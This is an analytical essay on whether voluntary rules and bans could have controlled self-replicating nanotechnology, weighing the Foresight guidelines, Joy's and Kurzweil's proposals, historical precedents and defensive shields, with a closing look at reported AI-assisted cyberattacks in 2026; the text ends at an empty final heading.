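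Jacobstein's explanation for the poor uptake is plausible, since few organizations were trying to build assemblers and most companies that called their work nanotechnology had little reason to sign. But it can't be the full explanation, because voluntary schemes also did badly when they avoided distant dangers altogether. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to report on the nanoscale materials they made. Bowman (2018), in a presentation on voluntary rules for nanotechnology, called the result "underwhelming," noting that companies failed to report about 90 percent of the different materials likely to be on the market. *International harmonization of nanotechnology governance*, a review of similar programs, describes their effects as "inconsistent and limited to date."

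Version 6 seems to have been the last version of the guidelines. The main voluntary codes that followed dealt with products that companies already had. In *A Framework for Responsible Nanotechnology*, Walsh and Medley present a procedure that the advocacy group Environmental Defense and the chemical company DuPont developed for managing the risks of nanomaterials. Under the Responsible Nano Code, which Nanowerk (2008) describes, companies were to make their boards or a senior executive accountable for how they used nanotechnology. In 2018, Bowman still listed the Foresight guidelines, beside a code of conduct from the chemical company BASF, as examples of industry regulating itself. The guidelines fit that label only loosely, because most of the people who wrote them came from outside industry.

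The institute put some of its effort into technical standards instead. Forrest had argued years earlier that interested parties could agree on safe designs and on tests for hazardous assemblers, then write them into standards. In July 2005 the institute joined the American group that advises the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on nanotechnology, with Forrest as its representative. Forrest reported on the first three years in *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*. He had begun with measurement and moved to terminology, where he directed colleagues to Drexler's definition of nanosystems and tried to restore the original meanings of "top down" and "bottom up." He called the process "glacial." ISO had not yet ratified a definition of "nanotechnology," and its members had put off the nanosystems branch of the vocabulary until they could recruit people who understood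 it.

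## Could such rules have been enforced?

An honest developer can follow a checklist without supervision, but enforcing a rule against everyone else requires a clear definition of a violation, a way to detect one, a penalty, and someone with the authority to impose it. Drunk-driving laws have all four: a blood-alcohol limit, police breath tests, the loss of a license, and courts that can take the license away. Both the Foresight guidelines and the inspections that Joy proposed fell well short of this.

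| Element | Foresight guidelines | Joy's inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violation | Fairly good: a machine able to copy itself in nature | Missing: no list of banned technologies |
| Detection | Weak: developers' own records and scores | Strong on paper: inspectors, open files, whistleblowers |
| Penalty | Weak: lost discounts, restricted access to tools, liability under laws not yet written | Missing in 2000; high insurance premiums later |
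| Authority | Missing | Missing |

The guidelines are strongest in their definitions. Although the drafters did not say exactly what counts as "natural", engineers could test whether a machine copies itself in river water. But only the developer would run that test, and the developer also kept the audit trails. From 2004 companies scored themselves, so a dishonest company could give itself a 5.

In the June 2000 text, the Foresight Institute proposed penalties that were mostly a boycott: governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow responsible guidelines should "if possible" have a harder time getting intellectual property, technology and access to markets. A boycott works only if the boycotters have something the offender cannot get elsewhere, and in 2000 nobody had a working assembler. The drafters admitted that any later enforcement would be imperfect, but hoped that unpredictable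 inspections and swift punishment would deter people.

A large fine might deter a company that wants money. Suppose inspectors have a 5 percent chance of catching a violation that is worth $10 million to the violator. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. A small company would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so its owners would be risking only what they had put in. Someone who wants to release a replicator would ignore the fine.

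Joy had the opposite problem, since his inspectors would have had wide powers but no list of what to look for. They would also have had trouble detecting forbidden work. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds pointed out that nanotechnologists worked with computers and with cheap, often homemade microscopes. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants in a nuclear program or unusual ingredients in a chemical weapons program, but a laboratory designing an assembler would resemble any other electronics or biology laboratory. Reynolds expected distinctive equipment to appear as the field matured, by which time a ban would have lost its credibility. This objection is stronger against a ban on the whole field than against a ban on replicators, because nobody can release a replicator that exists only as a design, so inspectors enforcing the narrower rule could wait for the equipment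 to appear. Jacobstein thought that nanotechnology might even help inspectors by providing better sensors, at least as long as they had more advanced technology than the people they inspected.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil also listed "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations" among the protections society would need, and noted that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out words in telephone calls. He acknowledged that this would put pressure on privacy. The proposal is uncomfortable coming from someone who called Joy's prescription totalitarian a month later. Such surveillance might expose a group that discussed its plans by phone, but would be much less likely to find one engineer working alone.

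Nobody in either scheme had the authority to close a laboratory. The Foresight Institute could not even withhold a grant, and Joy never settled who would employ his inspectors. Freitas and Merkle thought governments everywhere would almost certainly regulate replicators very tightly. Such regulation would supply the authority, but it would turn the rules into laws, whereas Kurzweil had presented his rules as professional ethics.

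### The 99.99 percent argument

In 2000, the guidelines' drafters argued that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but that a 99.99 percent effective one "would result in development and deployment" by the 0.01 percent who evaded it. Reynolds, who had taken part in the drafting, later raised the figure to 99.999 percent. He added that the evaders would probably be rogue states, which would then have a monopoly on the technology while everyone else lacked countermeasures.

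None of them specified what the percentage measured. One precise interpretation is the chance that a given laboratory obeys. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 laboratories could break a ban and that each obeys it with probability 0.9999, independently of the others.

- Expected number of violators: 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1
- Chance that all 10,000 obey: 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

A ban that sounds nearly perfect will probably have at least one violator. If each laboratory has a 0.9999 chance of obeying in a given year, the chance that they all obey for ten years is about 1 in 22,000. To be 99 percent sure that nobody cheats, each laboratory's chance of cheating has to be about one in a million.

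Real laboratories do not decide independently whether to obey the rules. A government that decides to cheat might involve a hundred of them, and scientists who watch one another tend to behave alike. For the same average level of obedience, this raises the chance of no violations above 37 percent, but any violations tend to come in groups.

The calculation does not depend on how broad the ban is. It gives 37 percent for both a ban on all nanotechnology and Kurzweil's rule against replicators, so the drafters' argument counts equally against the one firm technical rule in their own guidelines.

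They could reply that fewer people would have a reason to break a narrow ban. A ban on nanotechnology would forbid the main work of many of those 10,000 laboratories, and if each had a 1 percent chance of cheating, about 100 would cheat. A ban on replicators would forbid something that most manufacturers would have no use for, if Drexler and Phoenix were right about factories. If only 100 of the laboratories had any reason to build a replicator, and each obeyed with probability 0.9999, the chance that all of them obeyed would be 99 percent.

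This is a good reply for commercial laboratories, but it doesn't address people who want to cause harm. A narrow ban makes their work easier than a broad one would, because instruments, journals and trained staff remain available. Under a broad ban, they would have to develop most of the field in secret.

If nanotechnology advances by hundreds of small steps, as Kurzweil argued, a hidden laboratory would have to take most of them alone. The drafters overlooked this difficulty when they assumed that anyone who evades a ban will succeed. If a violator had only a 1 percent chance of finishing the machine, the chance that nobody builds it would rise from 37 percent to 99 percent. This favors a broad ban, at least while the technology is immature. By 2006 Jacobstein had changed "would result" to "could result," which is easier to defend.

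### What the gene-splicing rules achieved

The favorite precedent for voluntary rules was how biologists handled gene splicing, or recombinant DNA. Reynolds called the resulting system the most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century. Kurzweil (2006) was more guarded in *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, a talk from July 2005. He said that the biologists' Asilomar guidelines had "worked reasonably well" but were not foolproof, and that terrorists would obviously not follow them.

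According to Reynolds, scientists "generally observed" the moratorium that leading biologists called for in 1974. Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015) recounts that they lifted it at Asilomar the following February. In a study of the conference, Grace describes the group that designed the guidelines as mostly scientists, so most of the people who wrote the rules would also have to follow them.

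They also knew that legislators might impose worse rules if their voluntary restraint failed. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reprints the recollections of one of the four nonscientists at the meeting, whose job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if an organism escaped and caused harm.

Scientists generally followed the rules, but not strictly, so the stronger claim for this precedent, that they complied strictly and reported no accidents, is only partly true. In 1977 biologists in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put spliced genes into two patients abroad without the required approval, and he lost NIH grants as a result. These were ambitious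 scientists in a hurry, and the NIH could punish Cline because he depended on its money.

The record on accidents is better. Reynolds observed that the epidemics of cancer-bearing bacteria that early critics imagined never happened, and no known epidemic has come from a spliced organism since. But this record depends on researchers reporting accidents. Kurzweil complained to Congress in 2003 that a single death in a gene therapy trial brought congressional investigations and a temporary halt to all such research. After one such death in 1999, the NIH asked other researchers who used the same type of virus for their records. They sent in 691 reports of serious medical problems among their patients, only 39 of which they had submitted promptly, as the rules required. Many of the problems probably came from the patients' illnesses, but the NIH could not have known that without the reports.

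Biologists have wondered how much credit the rules deserve. Slides by Oye (2019) summarize a 2017 workshop at which David Baltimore, one of the organizers of Asilomar, looked back on the debate. Since nothing bad had happened, the question was whether James Watson had been right to want full speed ahead. The slides credit oversight at NIH-funded universities and responsible behavior by researchers, then add that "Mendel and natural selection took care of the rest," meaning that altered organisms tend to do badly outside the laboratory. They are therefore a poor guide to gray goo, which would thrive there. Speakers at the workshop also questioned whether the system would keep working as biotechnology spread and required less skill.

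The moratorium is weak evidence about a commercial technology, because nobody yet had a product to sell and biologists gave up some months of research and perhaps a few prizes. The years that followed are more informative, since companies outside the NIH's control kept submitting their experiments for review. One reason, according to Reynolds, is that standard licensing agreements required the company receiving a technology to follow the NIH rules. A patent holder could enforce the rules by contract, even where no government agency could. Nanotechnologists could have copied this arrangement if a company that supported the guidelines had owned a patent that everyone needed.

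### What the biological weapons ban achieved

Joy preferred a military precedent, the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. Joy called it a "shining example of relinquishment." He argued that the weapons took enormous effort to create, but once they existed, others could copy them easily, and they might reach rogue nations or terrorists, so the country was safer if nobody created them.

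A government that reasons this way has little desire to cheat, so the decision did not depend on inspectors. It was also easier than it looks, because the United States kept its nuclear weapons and could deter enemies without biological ones. The decision fits Kurzweil's proposal at least as well as Joy's, since the government gave up a class of weapons while biological research, including work on defenses against disease, continued.

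Jacobstein drew the opposite lesson from the treaty that followed, writing in the 2006 guidelines that the ban on biological weapons "was being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry." This is roughly accurate. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons program, partly through an organization that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

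The convention had few means of enforcement. It defines a violation partly by purpose, so a country may keep dangerous germs for peaceful or protective uses. It created no inspectorate, and a country that suspects another must complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet program therefore shows what can happen under a treaty that nobody enforces, but it is not evidence that inspections would have failed.

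Joy's plan mistakenly relied on extending biological weapons inspections that did not exist. Diplomats spent years negotiating a system of inspections, and in July 2001 the United States rejected their draft. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose both defense work and the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. Joy had predicted that companies would object to opening their files, and that objection helped to stop a much smaller scheme than his.

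The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Joy also cited, was a better model because its inspectors visit commercial factories. They can look for particular chemicals in militarily useful amounts, but a single replicator could be enough to do harm.

The history of biological weapons gave neither side much reassurance about commercial technology. Companies had no market for these weapons, so the American decision to give them up cost no industry its profits. The Soviet program is closer to the problem Joy described, in which legitimate and forbidden work look alike. Its civilian cover lasted well over a decade. An insider finally exposed the program, which supports Joy's emphasis on whistleblowers.

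### Three legal regimes

Reynolds's article compares three ways in which American law might have treated nanotechnology: prohibition, restriction to the military, and light regulation with civilian research.

Reynolds objected that a prohibition would be hard to define, require a large bureaucracy, drive work into hiding and have to work perfectly. A law against assemblers alone would leave research legal up to the last step, which would then be done in secret. A broader law would cover much of chip manufacturing and biotechnology, and officials would have to approve every project near the legal limit. The problem of definition also applies to Kurzweil's rules, which are narrower still. Reynolds nevertheless praised the Foresight guidelines, because he expected professional culture to achieve what a statute could not.

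He also thought that the US Constitution would treat Joy's and Kurzweil's proposals differently. A government can regulate research for safety, for instance by requiring laboratories to contain their replicators. A ban meant to keep people from learning something is much harder to reconcile with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Joy had already suspected that his ideas might require a constitutional amendment. The guilds he later proposed would have avoided some of this difficulty, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private associations.

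Military restriction is the strongest option on authority, because secrecy laws come with security clearances and criminal penalties. Its model was the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information is "born classified," or secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Reynolds retells the story of a scientist who had left the atomic program in 1948 and wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission in late 1953 to ask for a secure safe. The scientist had been doing calculations about nuclear weapons in a private laboratory and assumed that the results must be secret. The results were secret, and producing them had been illegal because the scientist had no clearance and could not get one.

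Nanotechnology would have created many more such cases, since far more people had the necessary knowledge and equipment. Reynolds thought secrecy would also make the technology less safe, because civilian users find faults that a closed military program misses. And it would put Pentagon officials in charge of any medical benefits, including treatments for aging.

The remaining option was light regulation on the biotechnology model. Reynolds argued that professional norms turn everyone in a field into a potential regulator, and that colleagues notice things officials do not. He also warned that strict laws can weaken control in practice. American law on toxic substances in the workplace was so demanding that each rule became a burden, and the responsible agency had regulated only ten substances.

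His case has a gap, however. He wrote that the real problem with nanotechnology "is not accident, but abuse," and then recommended a system whose good record concerns accidents. He knew that the other measures he discussed, such as licensing users and controlling exports, would give incomplete protection. When governments restrict explosives, for example, bombers turn to fertilizer and fuel oil. He was somewhat reassured that many nations had owned biological weapons for decades without making significant military use of them. But a government can expect retaliation if it uses such weapons, while a small anonymous group may not.

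### Rothblatt's monopoly

Rothblatt's article, one of three in Vita-More, Rothblatt and Blumberg (2006), *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, proposes a treaty to supply the missing authority. An international organization called IntelRep would have the exclusive right to produce self-replicating machines anywhere in the world. It was modeled on Intelsat, the organization that countries set up to own and run communications satellites together.

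Every country would get a small share of IntelRep for signing and could buy more. The organization would run competing laboratories on three land masses and sell the products of self-replication to its members, who would resell them at home. In return, members would let IntelRep monitor nanotechnology companies within their borders, check potential customers for signs of misuse, and prosecute anyone who infringed the monopoly. Rothblatt expected investors to pay for this. If the exclusive rights were worth a hypothetical $100 billion, IntelRep could raise much of that by selling stock.

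In theory, this is the strongest of the schemes. A violation is easy to define because any replicator that belongs to someone else is illegal, whatever its purpose or safeguards. IntelRep would detect violations, national courts would punish them, and the treaty would give both their authority. Kurzweil replied in the same issue, "I like this proposal." He wanted any self-replicating defenses to be in responsible hands.

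The scheme depends on countries prosecuting their own companies and, harder still, their own armies. The scheme also gives the inspector a reason to expand the dangerous activity. Rothblatt counted it as an advantage that the profit motive would encourage IntelRep's managers to take risks instead of behaving like bureaucrats. That may suit a satellite company. But the Foresight drafters thought manufacturers could do without replicators, while IntelRep would have shareholders who needed them. Rothblatt would also have allowed replicators outside controlled environments to help after disasters, if representatives of the affected people agreed.

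Intelsat is an imperfect model for a monopoly on something hidden, because other countries can see a satellite launch but not a vat of replicators in a basement. Intelsat had also lost its privileged position by then, and it became a private company in 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) still proposes it as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, partly because the technology would have mostly commercial uses.

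In an article based on a 2008 lecture, Rothblatt (2010) later added a smaller tool for individual organizations, suggesting that self-replicating nanotechnology be assigned levels of risk, as the Asilomar guidelines had done for gene splicing. A laboratory could use such levels without waiting for a treaty, but doing so would be voluntary.

### Which violations voluntary rules could reach

Voluntary rules could plausibly have prevented accidents in laboratories that accepted them. If a developer makes a replicator depend on an artificial vitamin, its escape is less dangerous even if no inspector ever visits. Kurzweil told Congress that the Foresight guidelines were "likely to be effective" against accidental release. Experience with the gene-splicing rules supports his view, though the evidence is weaker because most of the organisms were harmless.

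The rules could also have been enforced against some deliberate violators who had careers to protect. Cline knowingly broke the NIH rules, and losing grants was a real punishment. The Foresight guidelines could have had similar force only if a funder, patent holder or insurer had been willing to make compliance a condition of doing business. Otherwise, a scientist who ignored them risked little more than the disapproval of colleagues.

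Voluntary rules could not have stopped a government with a secret program, or an attacker who never intended to comply. At most, they could have made such efforts harder, by leaving fewer unprotected replicators to steal and by teaching people in the field to be suspicious of designs without safeguards. This limit is serious on Kurzweil's own terms, because the rules he recommended were best suited to preventing accidents, which he regarded as the smaller danger. In his 2005 talk, he said, "I do not think the main danger is actually from accidents," because a machine that could kill on a massive scale would have to be carefully engineered for a destructive purpose.

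## Could restraint survive the race Kurzweil predicted?

Most people tempted to break a rule about replicators would be developers who expected to lose a market or a war to someone less scrupulous, rather than careless or murderous people. Kurzweil believed that such competition drives all technology, and he made this one of his main arguments against Joy. But competition would also put pressure on anyone who promised to follow Kurzweil's own, narrower rules.

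Joy agreed that there was pressure to compete, and wrote in *Wired* that an arms race over GNR was perhaps the greatest risk because such a race is very hard to end once it begins. His example was the atomic bomb. American physicists started work on it because they feared Hitler would get one first, then carried on after Germany surrendered. The people developing GNR had no enemy like Hitler to excuse them, and Joy thought they were driven by habit, desire, the economic system and a "competitive need to know." He still wanted to stop the race, which Kurzweil thought was impossible.

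### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that technological progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps build the next. Success also attracts money, which accelerates progress further. A method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits. Engineers then switch to another method, and overall growth continues.

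Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy in 49 machines, starting with the mechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in the series, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

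He then generalized from computers to all technology and estimated that the overall rate of progress doubled about every ten years. At that pace, he said, the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. One way to get this figure is to add up the decades:

- First decade, at twice the rate of 2000: 20 years of progress
- Second decade, at four times the rate: 40 years
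- Tenth decade, at 1,024 times the rate: 10,240 years
- All ten decades: 20,460 years

This overstates the total by counting each decade at its final rate. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. The larger problem is that nobody has a unit for progress in general. Calculations per dollar are easy to measure, but inferring the pace of everything else from computers is much less secure.

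Whether relinquishment could work depends largely on what keeps the growth going. Kurzweil told Congress in 2003 that the main force was economic competition, and gave the example of speech-recognition software sold by one of his companies. Each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last. The company could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the current price, and it couldn't give away the one before that. Three competitors survived by staying close to one another in quality, while others, such as Speech Systems, went out of business. Kurzweil said that tens of thousands of projects were advancing technology in this way, each for its own commercial reasons, and that to stop them people would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition."

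This argument is persuasive about the general direction of technology, but it doesn't show that competition will produce every possible device. Kurzweil's law even suggests that it need not, because engineers who kept improving computers after vacuum tubes reached their limits could presumably keep improving manufacturing without one forbidden kind of machine. He also told Congress that the Great Depression was a minor blip, after which the economy ended up exactly where it would have been anyway. If the economy is that robust, it could probably also grow without self-replicating nanobots.

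### Three arguments against a broad ban

Kurzweil's phrase "economic suicide" describes a company or country that stops while its rivals continue. Speech Systems failed because customers could buy something better. If every company stopped at once, none would fall behind, although everyone would lose the benefits. The argument therefore holds only if some competitors will refuse to stop or will cheat.

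He stated this premise plainly two decades later. An open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained that he hadn't signed because those who agreed to a pause might fall far behind corporations or nations that did not. He also found the letter's criterion too vague and wanted a "more tailored" approach to safety, much as he had in 2000.

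Narrowing a ban doesn't remove the coordination problem, though. It helps only if the narrower rule forbids something competitors can do without, as the ban on blinding lasers did. A narrow ban on the most profitable product in a field would be nearly as hard to keep as a ban on the whole field.

Kurzweil's second argument was that a broad ban would drive work underground. In *Promise and Peril*, he warned that development would continue there without ethics or regulation and that terrorists, for example, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. In 2005 he added that the responsible people society relied on to build defenses would lack the tools to do so.

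Part of this counts against every ban, since somebody may build a replicator in secret whether the law forbids one machine or the entire field. But the loss of expertise is mainly a problem with broad bans. Under Kurzweil's rules, nanotechnologists would keep their laboratories and journals, and they would know enough to recognize a replicator and study ways to disable it. They would have no real replicators to test those defenses on, which is a serious drawback. Freitas's moratorium would have allowed software simulations, but programmers can simulate only the dangers they have thought of.

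The underground argument also fits badly with the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil thought technology advanced because companies sold each improvement and spent the money on the next. A secret laboratory has no customers, so by his own account it should soon fall behind unless a government pays for it.

His third argument was that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop GNR, and that even this would probably fail to avert the danger. He didn't expect such a system to arise, because he thought decentralized communication favored democracy. In 2005 he credited the defeat of the 1991 Soviet coup more to fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers than to Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank. Governments have since become much better at using electronic networks to watch people, which makes his reassurance less convincing now.

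The argument that a ban would require totalitarian enforcement is reasonable for miniaturization, where a ban would put inspectors in every chip plant. For smaller bans, Joy had a partial counterexample. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American government study, proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. Joy quoted the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought this would have prevented a secret arms race without an armed world government. A modified version went to the United Nations that June, but the members never adopted it. The plan fell well short of tyranny, but the rivals did not trust one another enough to accept it.

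A narrow ban may be as intrusive as a broad one. A replicator might fit in a test tube, so a government determined to find every one might have to watch everyone with the training to build them. Kurzweil expected similar surveillance. In 2005 he predicted dust-sized reconnaissance devices by the end of the decade. He also thought that by the 2020s people would have software running in their bodies and brains, and that the authorities would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it.

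### Max More's reply

Max More saw more clearly than Kurzweil that competition also threatens fine-grained relinquishment. In his reply to Joy, published by the Extropy Institute in May 2000, he wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large benefits and military uses. He called worldwide relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercion would turn into a dystopia. But he conceded that "less cautious or less benevolent developers" would refuse even the narrower form.

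More concluded that open societies should develop advanced technology faster, so that they could defend themselves against attacks and accidents from outside. This works only if outsiders don't learn the same things. If they do, attackers will also get their tools sooner, and rivals who feel threatened will speed up too.

Another of his reasons for going faster was that he saw aging and death as a "serial extinction" of human beings, which people overlook because it happens one person at a time. He also found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate," and wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds. Someone with these values will accept risks that Joy would not, and better evidence about enforcement would not settle that disagreement.

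But More allowed for people giving up "inherently dangerous means where safer technological paths are available." Whether a safer path is available is a better test of whether restraint could survive than how broad the ban is, because the temptation to break a rule depends on what people lose by obeying it.

### When a developer would hold back

A simple condition makes the test more exact. It is this reference's own, and none of the participants in the dispute used it. A developer abstains from building a forbidden device when

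A ≤ pF + h

where A is the advantage the developer would give up, p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty, and h is the developer's own share of the expected harm. All the amounts are in the same units, such as millions of dollars.

Suppose the advantage is 10, the penalty is 30 and the harm share is 1.

- At a detection probability of 0.2, the right side is 0.2 × 30 + 1 = 7, and the developer defects.
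- At a detection probability of 0.4, it is 0.4 × 30 + 1 = 13, and the developer abstains.

The developer's choice changes at a probability of 0.3. The developer's share of the harm is small because most of it would fall on other people. If the total expected harm is 1,000, the developer who defects in the first case has a net gain of 3, while everyone else together loses an expected 999. A developer who had to bear the whole 1,000 would abstain even without inspectors.

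The race matters because A depends on what rivals do. Suppose a developer loses 10 by abstaining while everybody else obeys, but 20 once a rival has built the device and begun to take customers. The detection probability needed to deter violations then rises from 0.3 to about 0.63. Inspectors who catch 40 percent of violations can therefore deter them only until one developer cheats successfully, after which all the others have a reason to follow.

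The law of accelerating returns could make this worse. If A doubled every decade while the penalty stayed the same, A would pass 31 in about 16 years, and then even certain detection would not deter anyone. But A is the advantage over the best lawful alternative. If that alternative is at least as good as the forbidden device and improves as quickly, A stays at or below zero however fast technology advances.

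The condition gives very different answers for three kinds of developer. The numbers here are again invented.

| Developer | A | p | F | h | pF + h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer with a good lawful alternative | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 | 1 | Abstains |
| Army | 50 | 0.4 | 30 | 1 | 13 | Builds |
| Attacker who wants the harm | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −20 | −20 | Builds |

If Phoenix and Drexler were right that factories work better without replicators, a manufacturer gains nothing by building replicators. It would abstain even without inspections, and competition would encourage restraint, because a company that wasted money on replicators would lose to one with an ordinary factory. A possible exception is a country that could not buy such factories. It might find a replicator worth having, since one smuggled machine could multiply into many.

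Kurzweil told Congress that it was highly unrealistic to expect military uses of nanobots to be "relinquished." The US Defense Department was already developing "smart dust," tiny robots that it could drop into enemy territory for surveillance. Kurzweil imagined billions of nearly invisible successors that would watch every square inch of ground, identify every weapon and destroy targets. He thought an enemy could counter them only with nanotechnology of its own. His testimony concerned nanobots in general, but by 2005 he also expected extensive military uses for self-replication.

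If the advantage is 50, better inspection doesn't help, because even certain detection raises the right side only to 31. It is also unclear who would impose the penalty on a great power. The main hope is that an army might fear retaliation, which raises F, or fear that the weapon would spread back to its own country, which raises h. But expiry dates and broadcast controls would weaken the fear of spread.

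Someone who wants the harm counts it as a gain, so h is negative. The penalty may also not matter to them. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that policing and nuclear deterrence both assume that people want to live. Inspectors might still catch such a person in time, but they cannot deter one. Kurzweil relied mainly on defense against these attackers.

### The technological immune system

Kurzweil told Congress that the task was to develop ethical and legal standards and defensive technologies quickly, and that "it is quite clearly a race." He used the broadcast architecture as an example of how the race might go. If the designer makes each machine destroy its copying instructions after use, an attacker can modify it to keep them. If the designer then gives the machines too little memory to hold the full instructions, the attacker can add more. The designer could next encrypt the instructions and set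 a time limit, but people had already broken similar protections on music files.

Kurzweil concluded that any protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication, so defenders must stay at least one step ahead. By 2005 he was willing to accept defenses "no more than a quick step behind." That is a large concession, because even a short delay would quickly multiply the number of defenders needed.

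Kurzweil proposed a technological immune system in which sentinel nanobots would call up defenders, or "blue goo," to destroy any replicators that got past the safeguards.

Drexler had proposed a shield of this kind in *Engines of Creation*. Joy wrote in *Wired* that nothing could prevent the shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere it was supposed to protect. He also compared such shields to the Reagan administration's planned defense against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had said that local defenses might let through "only" a few percent of the missiles, and that a national umbrella was nonsense. Clarke thought a total defense might be possible in a century or so, but expected the same technology to produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles.

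Kurzweil replied that nobody would choose to live without an immune system to avoid autoimmune disease. People without one would survive only a few weeks unless they were kept in extraordinary isolation. He added that a technological immune system would develop even if nobody planned it, because engineers would respond to each new threat, as they had with computer viruses.

The first part of this reply holds only if dangerous replicators are already loose. A person needs an immune system because germs are everywhere, but a world that had kept replicators out of the environment would take on the autoimmune risk for much less benefit. The comparison also leaves out that evolution tested the body's immune system on countless animals, and that a malfunction today harms one patient. Autoimmune diseases affect several percent of people, and a similar chance of serious malfunction would be alarming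 in a single system protecting the whole biosphere.

An example of what Joy feared has since occurred in computer security. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. No attacker was involved. Companies went on using security software, which also supports Kurzweil's view that people would rather have an imperfect defense than none. However, the damage to the computers was reversible, and companies restored most of them within days.

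### Did computer viruses remain a nuisance?

Kurzweil's main evidence that defense could keep up was the computer virus, a self-replicating entity that he said people had created and then largely controlled. In *Promise and Peril* he put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and networks, though he showed no calculation. In 2003 he told Congress that the danger remained "at a nuisance level," in an industry with no regulation and no certification of practitioners. He contrasted this with medicine, where scientists developing a treatment need official approval but a bioterrorist does not.

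Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses seldom kill. He argued that this strengthened his case, because more people are willing to release something harmless and society responds to it less vigorously. Fewer people would create a lethal replicator, he reasoned, and the response would be much stronger. It is reasonable to expect fewer creators, but a stronger response would help only if it came before the first successful attack.

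His description was fair for 2003, but there were already warning signs. That January, ten weeks before he testified, a worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the Internet within about ten minutes. It disabled cash machines and disrupted an emergency call center near Seattle. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals in much the same way, using an attack method leaked from the US National Security Agency. Again, a patch was available, but many organizations had not installed it.

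AI made this gap more dangerous in 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on the annual review of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the widely used Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws.

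Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, described the tools, which let AI agents search a target exhaustively, learn from their failures and run cheaply at scale. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. Security testers originally developed tools of this kind to find weaknesses before criminals did. This fits Clarke's prediction that work on defense would also produce weapons.

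The NCSC issued its next warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on December 1. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaws.

Parts of this record favor Kurzweil. The networks still work, and people get far more from them than attackers take. The NCSC said the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all of them, and the tools were noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now. AI was also helping companies find and repair flaws faster than ever. In its annual review, the agency expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but it warned that they would need investment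 and discipline to use it. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses were not yet mature.

Kurzweil's claim about regulation has held up much less well. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that people knew how to build secure products but that commercial incentives to do so were "not sufficient." The British government planned to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. The unregulated industry Kurzweil admired had produced good defenses but left many customers without them.

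A nanotechnological shield would lack both of the advantages that help computer networks recover from attacks. Nobody owns the biosphere or can install a repair across it, and nobody can restore it from a backup. Kurzweil's measure, damage as a fraction of benefit, suits losses that people recover from. If defenders face ten serious attacks a year and have a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that they stop every attack for fifty years is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. A company would be very happy with that record, but if the attacks used replicators able to destroy the biosphere, it would leave about a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. The same arithmetic underlies the Foresight drafters' argument against a 99.99 percent effective ban, and it weakens the case for shields just as much.

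### Where the forecast and the remedy fit together

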